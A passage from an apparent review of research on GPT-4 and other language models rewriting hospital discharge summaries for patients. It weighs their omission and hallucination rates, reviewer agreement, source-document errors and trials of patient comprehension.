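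Physicians on the team spent six weeks writing prompts separately. They went through hundreds of versions, met weekly to compare results and chose a prompt that included examples. They randomly selected 50 general medicine cases from the 5,025 discharge summaries that NYU Langone's hospitals produced in June 2023 and had GPT-4 rewrite those 50.

| | Original summaries | Plain-language versions |
|---|---|---|
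| Average length | 1,520 words | 338 words |
| Average reading grade | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| PEMAT understandability | 13% | 81% |

These are large improvements, though the two physicians who gave the PEMAT scores had also helped write the prompt. The accuracy results were much less encouraging. The team recruited 25 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and had two of them independently compare each plain version with its original, for a total of 100 reviews. The residents gave the top score, "completely correct," in 54 reviews. The researchers sorted the inaccuracies in the other 46 into 24 omissions, 4 hallucinations and 18 of other kinds, such as the one about water pills.

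One plain version gave chest pain as the reason the patient came to the hospital, although the original didn't mention it. This was the only hallucination counted as a safety risk. Another version included an infection with no basis in the record, and a third described dizziness that had improved, although the original recorded no improvement. The fourth reviewer reported wrong abbreviations and lab numbers.

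Two residents reviewed each of the 50 plain versions, and they flagged a possible safety risk in 18 of the 100 reviews. Those 18 flags could cover as few as 9 versions, if both reviewers always flagged the same ones, or as many as 18, if they never did. So at least one doctor flagged a possible safety risk in between 18% and 36% of the plain versions.

The true number is probably toward the top of that range, because the reviewers rarely saw things the same way. They agreed on whether a summary deserved the top accuracy score only 48% of the time, or for 24 of the 50 summaries. Together with the 54 top scores, that is enough to work out the rest:

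- Both reviewers gave the top score to 14 summaries.
- Both withheld it from 10.
- They split on the remaining 26.

If the reviewers had given the same number of top scores at random, they would have agreed about 50% of the time (0.54² + 0.46² = 0.50). Their actual agreement was no better than chance. If they also flagged safety risks independently of each other, the 18 flags would cover about 16 summaries.

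This is a serious weakness in the evidence, although the reviewers' comments describe specific errors. One resident could easily miss an error that another caught, or consider it too minor to mention. Each resident did only about four reviews, so they had little chance to settle on a common standard. A hospital that has one doctor check each plain version should expect the verdict to depend heavily on the doctor.

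Completeness was easier to judge, and the reviewers agreed 88% of the time. All eight elements were complete in 56 of the 100 reviews. The description of procedures was incomplete in 17 of the 43 reviews where the patient had had a procedure, and the history of the illness was incomplete in 25 of the 100.

The researchers think their prompt caused many of the omissions, because they had optimized it for readability, and short sentences on a single page leave little room to explain a complicated illness. Some omissions may also have come from the tool's design. One reviewer flagged two missing imaging findings as a safety concern, but the team had deliberately excluded diagnostic studies, so the reviewer may have found a flaw in that decision rather than in the model's work. Checkers therefore need to know what the tool is supposed to keep.

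The eight elements didn't include a medication list or a follow-up plan, because NYU puts what patients need to do in separate discharge instructions. The study therefore provides little evidence about wrong doses and missed appointments, which are among the errors most likely to hurt patients.

### Does having the original make omissions less serious?

Zaretsky and colleagues worried more about the 4 hallucinations than about the 24 omissions. They reasoned that anything the model leaves out is still in the original discharge summary, which patients can also read.

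An omission can do less harm than an invention. A patient who would never have understood the original is no worse off when the plain version leaves out a detail, but an invented diagnosis gives them a false belief. Patients at NYU also received separate instructions, so leaving a procedure out of the account of their stay might not have changed what they did at home.

Patients who need the tool can't easily find what it leaves out. They have to suspect that something is missing, with no sign of it in the plain version, and then search the original discharge summary, which is more than four times as long and much harder to read.

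The argument applies equally to hallucinations, since a patient can also check an invented statement against the original. Inventions may even be easier to catch than omissions, because the patient can see the statement and question it. Patients usually know whether they had chest pain, but if the plain version leaves out a lung nodule that nobody told them about, they can't notice the gap from memory.

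An omission can also change the meaning of what remains. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes an AI draft that correctly recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A patient reading a plain version of that draft would reasonably think the tablets were treating the original infection, and might stop taking them once they felt better. One physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

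The researchers' argument seems reasonable for background details but wrong for anything the patient has to act on. When Reimann's model left out two referrals to the hospital, their presence in the clinical report did little to protect patients who had only read the plain version. It is therefore more useful to count how often the tool omits a referral, a test, a medication change or a warning sign than to count all omissions.

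### Errors in medicines and follow-up

An Australian study from 2024 covered the material the NYU team left out. In *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn 100 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital into instructions for patients, with lists of medicines and follow-up actions. Two investigators trained in medicine or pharmacy scored each result separately and settled disagreements through group discussion.

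| | Medicines | Follow-up actions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that included everything in the summary | 90% | 50% |
| Outputs that added nothing new | 97% | 58% |
| Average share that was correct | 85% | 78% |
| Agreement on whether everything was included (kappa) | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the NYU study, kappa for agreement on the top accuracy score works out to slightly below zero.

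The model handled medicines much better than follow-up actions, and the raters also found medicines easier to check. This is probably because a discharge summary usually lists medicines in one place, while follow-up tasks may be scattered through the narrative. If "Will need repeat potassium" appears in the middle of a paragraph, someone has to act on it, but two checkers may disagree about whether it belongs in the patient's list. A hospital could make both rewriting and checking easier by having clinicians put every follow-up task in one list before the model rewrites the summary.

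The investigators found potentially harmful safety issues caused by the AI in 18 of the 100 outputs, and less serious problems in 28. Six outputs had safety issues that involved hallucinations. In one, the original called for one 400 mg tablet of carbamazepine, a drug used mainly for epilepsy, twice a day, but the AI version called for two, doubling the daily dose from 800 to 1,600 mg. The drug, tablet strength and frequency were all correct, so a program would have to check the number of tablets, not just search for "carbamazepine 400 mg", to catch the error.

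New follow-up actions appeared in 42 outputs, far more than had harmful hallucinations. Many were presumably sensible, such as advice to see a doctor if symptoms return, but they are still a problem because the patient will assume they come from the ward team. A generic "rest for a few days" could contradict a surgeon who wants the patient to start walking immediately.

The study used GPT-3.5, which is very old by current standards. The hospital had also removed identifying details from the summaries, leaving gaps that sometimes made the output hard to judge. The model lowered the average reading grade only from 10.7 to 10.1, although it reduced the share of difficult words from about 40% to 31%.

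### What newer models get wrong

Newer models make fewer errors of some kinds, but the evidence comes mostly from related tasks and researchers count the errors in different ways.

*AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes the closest recent comparison, in which researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tested small open models from four families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Three experts in accessible writing each adapted the same 50 Spanish medical reports to an international plain-language standard. The researchers used the originals and the 150 adaptations to train and test the models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, one of the smaller models, had the best overall balance of efficiency, robustness and performance, while the larger RigoChat did best on quality and readability.

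All four model families made the same three kinds of error. They removed details that patients needed (the researchers call this oversimplification), invented or altered facts, and produced incoherent text with broken sentences or sudden jumps. Incoherence is the least dangerous because any reader can see it. The errors remained even though the models were trained on careful human rewrites.

Studies of imaging reports have found lower rates. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a review of simplified radiology reports, puts clinically relevant hallucinations or distorted qualifiers at about 2% to 7% of outputs. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, clinicians found one hallucination in 60 patient-friendly heart ultrasound reports, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The model had wrongly inferred from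 a single abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker, an error likely to frighten the patient. Imaging reports are much shorter than discharge summaries and rarely contain medicines or appointments, so the rates for discharge summaries are probably higher.

For longer documents, most of the newer evidence concerns summaries written for clinicians. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 100 visits. GPT-3.5 produced error-free summaries in 10% of cases and GPT-4 in 33%. According to an earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, most of GPT-4's hallucinations either involved details that the hospital had removed for privacy or were made-up follow-up instructions or advice on when to return.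 The hospital could fix the privacy problem by using complete records. The invented advice is more worrying for patients because they are most likely to act on that part of the summary.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Stanford used in 2025, hallucinated much less. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported hallucinations in 2, omissions in 25 and inaccuracies in 20. The tool's design, as well as the model, may have contributed to the improvement. The tool wrote a draft, refined it and then checked it for hallucinations, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

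| Study | Model | Text | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaretsky and colleagues | GPT-4 | Summary for patients | 24 of 100 reviews | 4 of 100 reviews |
| Stanceski and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Instructions for patients | 50 of 100 lacked at least one action | 42 of 100 had a new action |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Emergency summary for clinicians | 47 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hospital course for clinicians | 25 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

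The studies in the table checked for errors in different ways, and closer checking finds more errors, so the table is not a ranking. The NYU researchers sorted each inaccurate review into one category, while Stanceski and colleagues compared every medicine and action. The Stanford physicians gave feedback on drafts during ordinary work.

Measured error rates depend heavily on how summaries are checked. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an evaluation of Epic's IP Insights, a tool already used to summarize patients' charts for hospital staff. Researchers in a seven-hospital system built an AI detector that split each summary into separate statements and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about 7 of the 60 statements in an average summary. That sounds very different from hallucinations in 2% of drafts.

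The detector makes mistakes too. In a validation test on five summaries, it disagreed with physicians about 3% of the statements. Even if all of those disagreements were false alarms and the same rate held elsewhere, false alarms would account for only about a quarter of the flags. Many of the rest could be trivial, since the 11.79% counts a wrong dose and a slightly wrong date the same way. But the result suggests that a doctor who judges a summary by overall impression will miss many errors.

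The researchers also had the tool regenerate summaries and compared 385 pairs, of which only 37.9% had the same meaning. A hospital that approves a tool after checking a sample has therefore not checked the text each patient will receive, and staff who regenerate a summary after reviewing it need to review the new version too.

### Errors that were already in the summary

All the comparisons between plain versions and discharge summaries treat the summary as correct. Zaretsky and colleagues explicitly used the original as the standard of accuracy, as most such studies do. A plain version with a perfect score is faithful to the summary, but the summary may be wrong.

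Suppose a doctor types "apixaban 50 mg twice daily" instead of 5 mg. Apixaban is a blood thinner, and a pharmacist would see at once that the dose is far too high. A faithful plain version would tell the patient to "take 50 mg of apixaban twice a day to prevent blood clots." A checker who compares the two texts would find no error, and most patients wouldn't know the dose was wrong, though the label on the box might make them wonder. An instruction to copy every number exactly, like the one in the intensive care prompts, would carry the mistake into the plain version.

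It would also be unsafe for the model to correct the dose silently, because it would be guessing what the doctor meant. It should stop and send the question to a clinician. It should do the same when the summary contradicts itself, for example when the narrative says the team stopped a drug that is still on the medication list. Other gaps don't look like errors. The primary care doctor couldn't tell from the summary why the hospital had stopped a patient's thyroid drug, even though nothing in it was false.

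*Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research showing that ordinary discharge reports are often incomplete or late, or lack a usable plan for after discharge. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, describes a study in which clinicians checked 649 doctor-written summaries against the full records. They gave 45.1% of the summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information. For the actions and plans after discharge, which matter most to patients, 51.5% scored 3 or higher.

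If anything like this holds elsewhere, errors in the source could be as big a problem for patients as errors in the rewriting. Plain language might make some source errors easier to catch. A patient who wouldn't understand "PCN allergy" may read "you are allergic to penicillin" and know that it isn't true, though patients can only correct facts they already know.

Stanceski and colleagues recorded whether each safety issue came from the AI or from the original summary. Hospitals should do the same, because the two kinds of issue need different fixes. For example, changing the prompt won't correct a medication list that was already wrong in the original summary.

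### When AI also drafted the summary

When the discharge summary is itself an AI draft, the patient's version may start from a better or a worse text.

There is good evidence that AI can write better summaries than doctors. In the London study, 26.2% of 645 drafts by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reached the same potential-harm score, compared with 45.1% of the doctors' summaries. At Stony Brook University in New York, researchers used the newer GPT-5.2 to summarize 60 long hospital stays. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that physician reviewers preferred the AI summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them than in the doctors' versions. There was no significant difference in potential harm. One would expect AI to help most with long stays, since a doctor may have weeks of notes to read.

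The earlier *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* was less favorable to AI. Reviewers of summaries from 100 hospital stays in San Francisco liked the doctors' and the AI's equally, but the AI narratives were more likely to contain errors. The potential for harm was low overall. The newer results may reflect better models, better prompts or more rushed doctors in the comparison group. Either way, there is no reason to assume an AI-drafted source is worse than one written by a doctor.

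In the Stanford pilot, the tool wrote its drafts overnight from the clinical notes. According to epocrates, many omissions were events that happened after the draft was finished, or lab and pathology results stored outside the notes. Others were details the model failed to identify as important. Omitting late events is a particular concern for patients because doctors often settle the final doses and appointments on the morning of discharge. A hospital should therefore generate the patient's version from the signed summary and the final medication list, not the overnight draft.

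Using AI both to draft the discharge summary and to rewrite it in plain language can also omit more than using it for one step. Physicians found omissions in 25% of Stanford's drafts, and reviewers in New York reported omissions as the main inaccuracy in 24% of their reviews of plain-language versions. If nobody corrected the drafts and the two steps failed independently, 1 − (0.75 × 0.76) = 43% of patients' versions would be missing something. This is a rough illustration, because the studies used different models and documents, and Stanford's physicians could edit the drafts before using them. The same model might also make the same error in both steps. If it classes a lung nodule as unimportant and leaves it out of the summary, the plain-language step never receives that finding.

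The plain version is harder to check when a model also wrote the discharge summary, because the reviewer may be comparing one AI text with another. A reviewer has some reason to treat the summary as the standard if a doctor wrote it from direct knowledge of the patient. But if a model added an invented infection to the summary, the same error in the plain version will look well supported. To catch it, the reviewer has to go back to the notes, test results and medication orders.

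Stanford's tool made checking easier by linking each statement to the note it came from. If a rewriting tool kept those links, a reviewer could click on "you had an infection" in the patient's version and see what the doctor wrote. The links wouldn't show what had been left out, so the reviewer would still need a list of what the patient's version must include. Stanford has since replaced its tool with a similar one from its records supplier, so its doctors now rely on software that the pilot didn't test.

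## What controlled studies found about comprehension of rewritten summaries

Three studies are the main evidence so far on whether patients understand plain-language versions written by AI. In all three, people who read the AI version did better on questions about what they had read than people who read the original. Such tests are needed because readability scores and doctors' ratings can't show whether patients understand a text.

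In the United States, *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave patients of Duke University's health system four discharge summaries each, two in the original wording and two rewritten by GPT-4. In Germany, *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) recruited standardized patients, who are trained to play patients in teaching or research. In Italy, *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) tested adults from the general public and, separately, medical and nursing students.

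| Study | Readers | Source documents | Result with the original | Result with the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 553 patients | 4 | 1.9 of 4 questions right | 3.1 of 4 questions right |
| Bert and colleagues, general public | 341 adults | 1 | Median score 2 of 5 | Median score 4 of 5 |
| Bert and colleagues, students | 791 students | 1 | Median score 3 of 6 | Median score 4 of 6 |
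| Holderried and colleagues | 48 standardized patients | 3 | 38.5% of key points fully stated | 45.7% of key points fully stated |

### How much better readers did

The Duke team chose one real discharge summary for each of four common reasons for admission: heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They removed the identifying details and asked GPT-4 for a detailed summary suitable for a patient with low health literacy. After each document, readers answered four multiple-choice questions about why the patient was admitted, what happened during the stay, which medicine to take afterward and why the patient needed to see a specialist.

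Readers got about 1.2 more questions right with the AI version (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.26). They also finished in about two and a half minutes instead of nearly five and a half, according to Kumar and colleagues' slides. Everyone read both kinds of text, so differences in education between groups can't explain the gain.

The test was fairly easy, though. Readers could recognize a multiple-choice answer they couldn't have produced themselves, and if each question had four options, guessing every time would give one right answer on average. Four questions also cover only a small part of a hospital stay. Readers could get full marks from a short text that kept those four facts but dropped much of the rest, and the halved reading time suggests that GPT-4 condensed the summaries a good deal.

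The Italian researchers wrote a discharge letter for an invented patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, and used GPT-4's rewrite without editing it. The students received a longer letter than the general public. A survey program assigned each person one version based on whether their age was odd or even. Participants did not know that there were two versions or that AI had written one of them. After adjusting for differences such as education and health literacy, comprehension scores were higher with the rewrite, by about 1.4 points out of 5 for the general public and 0.9 out of 6 for the students.

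Assigning people by odd or even age is not true randomization, but whether someone's age is odd or even probably doesn't affect how well they understand a letter. Dropouts look like a bigger problem, since about a quarter of the participants from the general public didn't complete the comprehension questions. Bert and colleagues calculated a worst case in which every missing reader of the AI letter scored 0 and every missing reader of the original scored 5. The gain would then disappear (−0.17 points), but this case is extremely unlikely, particularly because the two groups dropped out at almost the same rate (25.5% and 26.2%).

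The marking is a more realistic concern. Some questions were open-ended, and the researchers marked the answers without hiding which letter the person had read. They also didn't measure whether a second marker would have agreed. A marker who expected the AI letter to work better could easily have marked its readers' answers more generously.

The study gives another reason to distrust readability scores. On the Italian formula the team used, where a higher score means easier text, the general public's AI letter scored 48.6 and the original 49.9. By that measure the AI letter was very slightly harder to read, and it was only 23 words shorter, yet the median comprehension score doubled. The improvement must have come from something the formula doesn't measure, probably the explanations and the order of the information.

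The gain in the German study was much smaller, perhaps mainly because of how the study tested comprehension. Four physicians listed 24 key points for each of three cases (high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease). Each standardized patient received one case, read either the discharge letter or the AI version, answered open questions in their own words, and then did the same with the other version. Two clinicians marked each key point as fully stated, partly stated or missing, without being told which version the person had read. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97).

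With the AI version, missing points fell from 34.8% to 24.3%, and partly stated points rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. The researchers excluded five key points that GPT-4 had omitted from its versions, but they say including them did not change the overall pattern.

Explaining two dozen points in your own words is harder than picking four answers from a list. The German study's readers were also unusual, since 24 of the 38 whose education the team recorded had a university degree, and people who regularly play patients probably know more medical vocabulary than most of the public. In the Italian study, readers with a healthcare background gained about 0.5 points from the AI letter, compared with 1.7 for everyone else. If the same applies to standardized patients, the German result may understate what an ordinary reader would gain.

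But these readers were also healthy, unhurried and free to look back at the text while they answered. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand less of both versions. Even in these good conditions, readers of the AI version failed to mention about a quarter of the key points. Some may have understood a point but thought it too obvious to write down, so the share they actually missed could be somewhat lower.

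### Which information gets through

The German study is the most useful for tool designers because it shows which parts of the letter became easier to understand.

| Topic | Fully stated with the original | Fully stated with the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Organization, such as follow-up appointments | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
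| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

Patients' understanding of their medicines improved most, which is encouraging because it is usually so poor. The original letters listed medicines in a compact table without explanation. GPT-4 wrote out what had changed and why each drug was prescribed, noting for example that metformin and empagliflozin help control blood sugar. A clinician could also explain each drug's purpose by adding a "What it's for" column to the table.

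The gain for preventing complications looks tiny partly because the table counts only complete answers. *AI Patient Letters Improve Discharge Understanding*, a news report on the study, adds that the share of points readers stated only partly on this topic rose from 22.5% to 32.8%. The share they missed entirely therefore fell from about 51% to 37%, a larger drop than the average for all topics. The AI version seems to have made many readers aware of a risk without giving them a full understanding of it. For example, a reader might learn that low blood sugar is a danger but not connect trembling hands with the need to eat something sugary.

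For lifestyle advice, there was hardly any improvement by either measure. Readers missed about 30% of the points with the original and 29% with the AI version.

Holderried and colleagues also divided the key points into those that readers only had to find and repeat, such as a dose, and those they had to interpret, such as why a symptom matters. With the AI version, the share of complete answers rose by about seven percentage points for the first kind and eight for the second, so it helped readers interpret information as well as find it. The points that needed interpretation were still harder, and they made up five of the six that at least half of the readers missed. These included muscle symptoms as a side effect of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and the risk that dehydration poses to the kidneys.

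This pattern makes sense. A patient can follow "Take one tablet twice a day" as written, but following "Drink enough, because dehydration can damage your kidneys" requires noticing a hot day or a stomach bug, recognizing the risk and doing something about it. Plain words help patients understand the advice, but they still have to work out when it applies and what to do. The researchers suggest adding pictures, short videos or teach-back for this material, although they didn't test any of these.

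In Italy, the AI letter didn't help the general public or the students find the date of the follow-up appointment, the only thing it didn't improve. Bert and colleagues think this is because both letters already stated the date clearly. The German gain for organization is consistent with this result because it covered follow-up tasks generally. A model can help when tasks are vague or hard to find, but a date that is already clear doesn't need rewriting. Copying appointments directly from the record therefore shouldn't reduce comprehension.

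The three studies tested what readers understood soon after reading a text or with it still in front of them. None tested readers again days later, so the results don't show what patients would remember the following week if they had lost the letter.

### Measured and perceived comprehension

The Duke readers also rated how well they understood each summary and how confident they felt. Their perceived comprehension rose from 12.6 to 14.9 points out of 16. Confidence rose from 4.3 to 6.3 points, but the team's slides give the maximum as 8 in one place and 12 in another.

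The maximum confidence score is probably 8. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a news service written by physicians, readers rated their understanding on a five-point scale and their confidence on a three-point scale. If both scales start at 0, four ratings add up to a maximum of 16 for understanding and 8 for confidence. Confidence would then have risen from about half the maximum to nearly four-fifths. If the confidence scale instead ran from 1 to 3, the lowest possible total would be 4, and readers of the original summaries would have had almost no confidence, which would be odd given how highly they rated their understanding.

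Readers of the original summaries rated their understanding at 79% of the maximum but answered only 48% of the quiz questions correctly. With the AI version, the figures were 93% and 78%. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them shouldn't be taken too literally. But it suggests that many people think they have understood a clinical document when they haven't, as parents did in one of the studies Hoek reviewed. A hospital that had only asked for ratings would have underestimated how much the AI version helped.

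In Italy, the ratings changed much more. Members of the general public rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5. Their median rating for ease of reading and understanding was 1 for the original and 4 for the AI letter. Their median rating for being able to follow the instructions without asking for further explanation rose from 2 to 4. Even among the students, who were learning to work with such documents, it rose from 2 to 3.5.

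At least a quarter of the members of the general public who read the AI letter scored 2 or less out of 5 on the comprehension questions. Bert and colleagues report these scores separately from readers' ratings of whether they could act without further explanation, so we can't tell how many of the low scorers also felt ready to manage alone. Hospitals should worry most about those readers, because they have no reason to phone the ward, as someone who feels confused might. Future studies could easily report how many readers were both confident and mistaken, since these studies already collect both answers from each person.

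Other studies measured only perceived comprehension. In *A quality improvement project of patient perception of AI-generated discharge summaries* (Bass, Bodimeade and Choudhury, 2025), 47 parents of children having their tonsils out in Britain compared two letters by ChatGPT with two by doctors. They found the AI letters easier to read and rated their medical information as better. Parents can judge how easy a letter is to read well enough, but few could know whether its medical information was correct or complete. Results like this are useful for choosing a tone and layout, but they provide little evidence about whether a parent would recognize dangerous bleeding after the operation.

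### Which readers gain most

Patients who struggle most with the original summary should benefit most from a plain-language version. The evidence for this is promising but weaker than the evidence that comprehension improves on average.

In the Duke study, the AI version helped Black and Hispanic readers, and people who reported less health knowledge, more than it helped other readers. In preliminary figures from Kumar and colleagues, Black readers scored 0.63 points lower than White readers with the original summaries, after the team adjusted for other factors related to health literacy. With the AI version, the difference was 0.22 points, about a third of the original gap, although the slides describe the disparity as eliminated.

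Part of the narrowing may come from the quiz itself. The maximum score is 4, so a reader who got 3 right with the original can gain only one point, while a reader who got 1 right can gain three. A longer, harder test could show whether the better readers also improved in ways that four questions couldn't detect.

The dropouts make these results harder to apply to other patients. Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and Black participants and those without a bachelor's degree were more likely to drop out. This matters less for the comparison between the two versions, because everyone who finished read both. But the larger gains among Black readers come from those who were willing and able to work through four medical documents. Some people may have dropped out because the originals were so difficult, and a plain version might help them even more. Others may have found any long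 text too much.

The finding for Hispanic readers is even weaker because they made up only 2% of the people who finished, or about 11 readers. The team had tried to recruit more and lists the small number as a limitation. It also recruited through the patient portal and accepted only people who could read English, and 71% of those who finished had at least a bachelor's degree. Most of these participants are not the patients who have the most difficulty with discharge papers.

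In Italy, the AI letter nearly closed the gap between the public and people with a healthcare background. The median score rose from 1 to 3.5 out of 5 among the public, and from 3 to 4 among healthcare workers and students. Lay readers of the AI letter did about as well as healthcare workers and students who had read the original.

In the same study, however, readers of the AI letter who had university degrees did better than those who had left school earlier. Among readers of the original, education made no significant difference, perhaps because so many people without medical training did badly whatever their education. If so, the AI version could raise nearly everyone's score and still widen the gap between well-educated and less-educated patients. The researchers analyzed the two groups of readers separately, which isn't enough to prove that the gap widened, but it would be a mistake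 to assume that plain language automatically reduces inequality.

A hospital that wants to help patients with low health literacy therefore has to test its tool with them. An online survey will mostly reach people who are comfortable with online surveys, so the hospital could instead recruit on the wards, read the questions aloud and pay people for their time.

### What the AI version is compared with

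All three comprehension studies compared a text written for patients with one written mainly for doctors. This comparison is fair if patients would otherwise have only the discharge summary. But many hospitals already give patients separate instructions, and the gain in comprehension over those may be much smaller.

Huang, Safranek and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, compared discharge instructions generated by GPT-4 with Epic's standard after-visit summary, which included ready-made advice from a patient-education library. GPT-4 worked from notes an emergency physician wrote for five fictional visits. The researchers put both versions into the same layout and randomly showed one set to each of 156 people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. None had significant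 medical training.

The readers rated 11 sections of the instructions on whether the text explained why the information mattered, whether it was easy to understand and whether it met their expectations. GPT-4's version was significantly better in only one of these 33 comparisons, the explanation of when to return to the emergency department. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

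About 86% of readers found GPT-4's advice on when to return clear, compared with 77% for the standard version. With about 80 people in each group, a difference this size could easily be due to chance. It could still be real, because GPT-4 tailored its warnings to the patient's symptoms, which a general leaflet can't do.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the rest of GPT-4's instructions were no worse than the standard ones. This goes beyond their evidence, because a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. To show that a text is no worse, researchers need to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable, then rule out a larger difference. The study also measured only perceived comprehension, and it excluded 31 people who failed a quiz about the fictional visit, who may have been the readers most likely to find one of the versions confusing.

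A Croatian trial published in 2026 compared summaries by ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, with plain-language summaries already published by Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. At the University Hospital of Split, 133 patients with breast cancer read about exercise during treatment and about psychological support. Half received the ChatGPT summaries and the others received Cochrane's. There was no significant overall difference between the groups in comprehension, clarity, trust or intention to follow the advice. A further analysis suggested that the two kinds of summary were equivalent on these measures, but the researchers only added it after the trial.

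These were summaries of research, so the result may not apply exactly to a discharge summary full of doses and appointments, but it suggests that readers benefit from plain language whoever writes it. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) cites an Austrian trial in which people were also more satisfied with discharge letters that humans had simplified than with standard ones.

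Studies of imaging reports fit the same explanation, that a rewrite can add more when the original is harder to understand. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* reports large improvements in readers' ratings, but warns that one text was written for professionals and the other for patients. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients compared original scan reports with AI summaries. The summaries were rated more comprehensible by 1.19 points for simple cases and 1.60 points for complex ones.

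The older readers in Reimann's study preferred the AI's plain versions to the doctors', which is evidence against this explanation. However, they only gave ratings and didn't answer questions about the content.

The main advantage of AI may therefore be that it can produce plain-language summaries with little work from staff, since few wards have time for doctors to rewrite every patient's summary by hand. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should compare its output with what its patients receive now. A large gain in comprehension is realistic if they get only a clinical letter, but the tool may add little except an explanation of the stay if they already get good instructions.

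### Patients reading about their own stay

Most participants in these studies read a stranger's discharge summary. Patients reading their own have some advantages, because they know what happened to them and have a strong reason to care. But they may also be in pain, short of sleep, frightened or in a hurry to leave.

The best trial in real inpatients so far is reported in *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2026), by the German team that also compared two ways of prompting GPT-4o. The team randomly gave 128 adults leaving the internal medicine department of a hospital in Wuppertal either the standard discharge summary or a patient version written by GPT-4o and reviewed by the treating doctor. The patients then filled in a questionnaire on patient activation, which means the knowledge, skills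 and confidence to look after their own health.

Patients with the AI version typically scored 9.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1). To get this figure, the researchers compared each patient in one group with each patient in the other and took the median difference. This clear result from a randomized trial shows that the benefit isn't limited to volunteers reading invented letters.

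But the questionnaire relies on what patients say about themselves, so someone could feel well informed and ready to manage their medicines while being wrong about a dose. The patients also answered at discharge, before they had to manage their care at home. And since the control group received a summary written for doctors, the trial can't show how the AI version compares with good discharge instructions.

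A smaller trial at NYU Langone Health, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, enrolled 61 patients from general medicine wards and finished in May 2025. Half were to receive instructions written by GPT-4 in addition to the usual documents. The team doesn't appear to have published the results. With about 30 patients per group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether patients benefited from the AI's wording or from having an extra document.

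Two larger trials in Dresden each aim to enroll 300 neurosurgery patients, one with outpatients about to discuss their treatment and the other with patients going home after an operation. Half of each group receives a plain-language version of their medical documents, which a system based on Anthropic's Claude writes and a person checks against the original. The main outcome is how patients rate the conversation with their doctor. Hasani and colleagues measure understanding with a single self-report question. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

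The team expected to publish in summer 2026. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) reports that patients who received such summaries before seeing a neurosurgeon described better interactions. The setting matches that of the Dresden outpatient trial. A better conversation is valuable in itself, and patients may well learn more from it than from the document, but it isn't a measure of comprehension.

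In April 2026, the Technical University of Munich was recruiting 150 cancer patients for a trial, *LLM-Generated Plain-Language Patient Synopses to Improve Comprehension in Hematology and Oncology (oncOPAL)*, to test whether an AI rewrite helps them understand their discharge letter. All of them receive the standard letter, and half also receive the plain-language version after a physician has approved it. The hospital runs the model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, on its own computers, according to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials.

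Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial testing how well hospital patients understand an AI rewrite of their own discharge summary. Such a trial wouldn't be very difficult. A nurse could phone patients a few days after discharge, as Weerahandi's interviewers did, and ask why they were in the hospital, what changed in their medicines, when their next appointment is and what should make them call for help. Someone would have to check each answer against that patient's record, which takes more work than marking 500 answers about the same letter.

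### Applying these results to newer models

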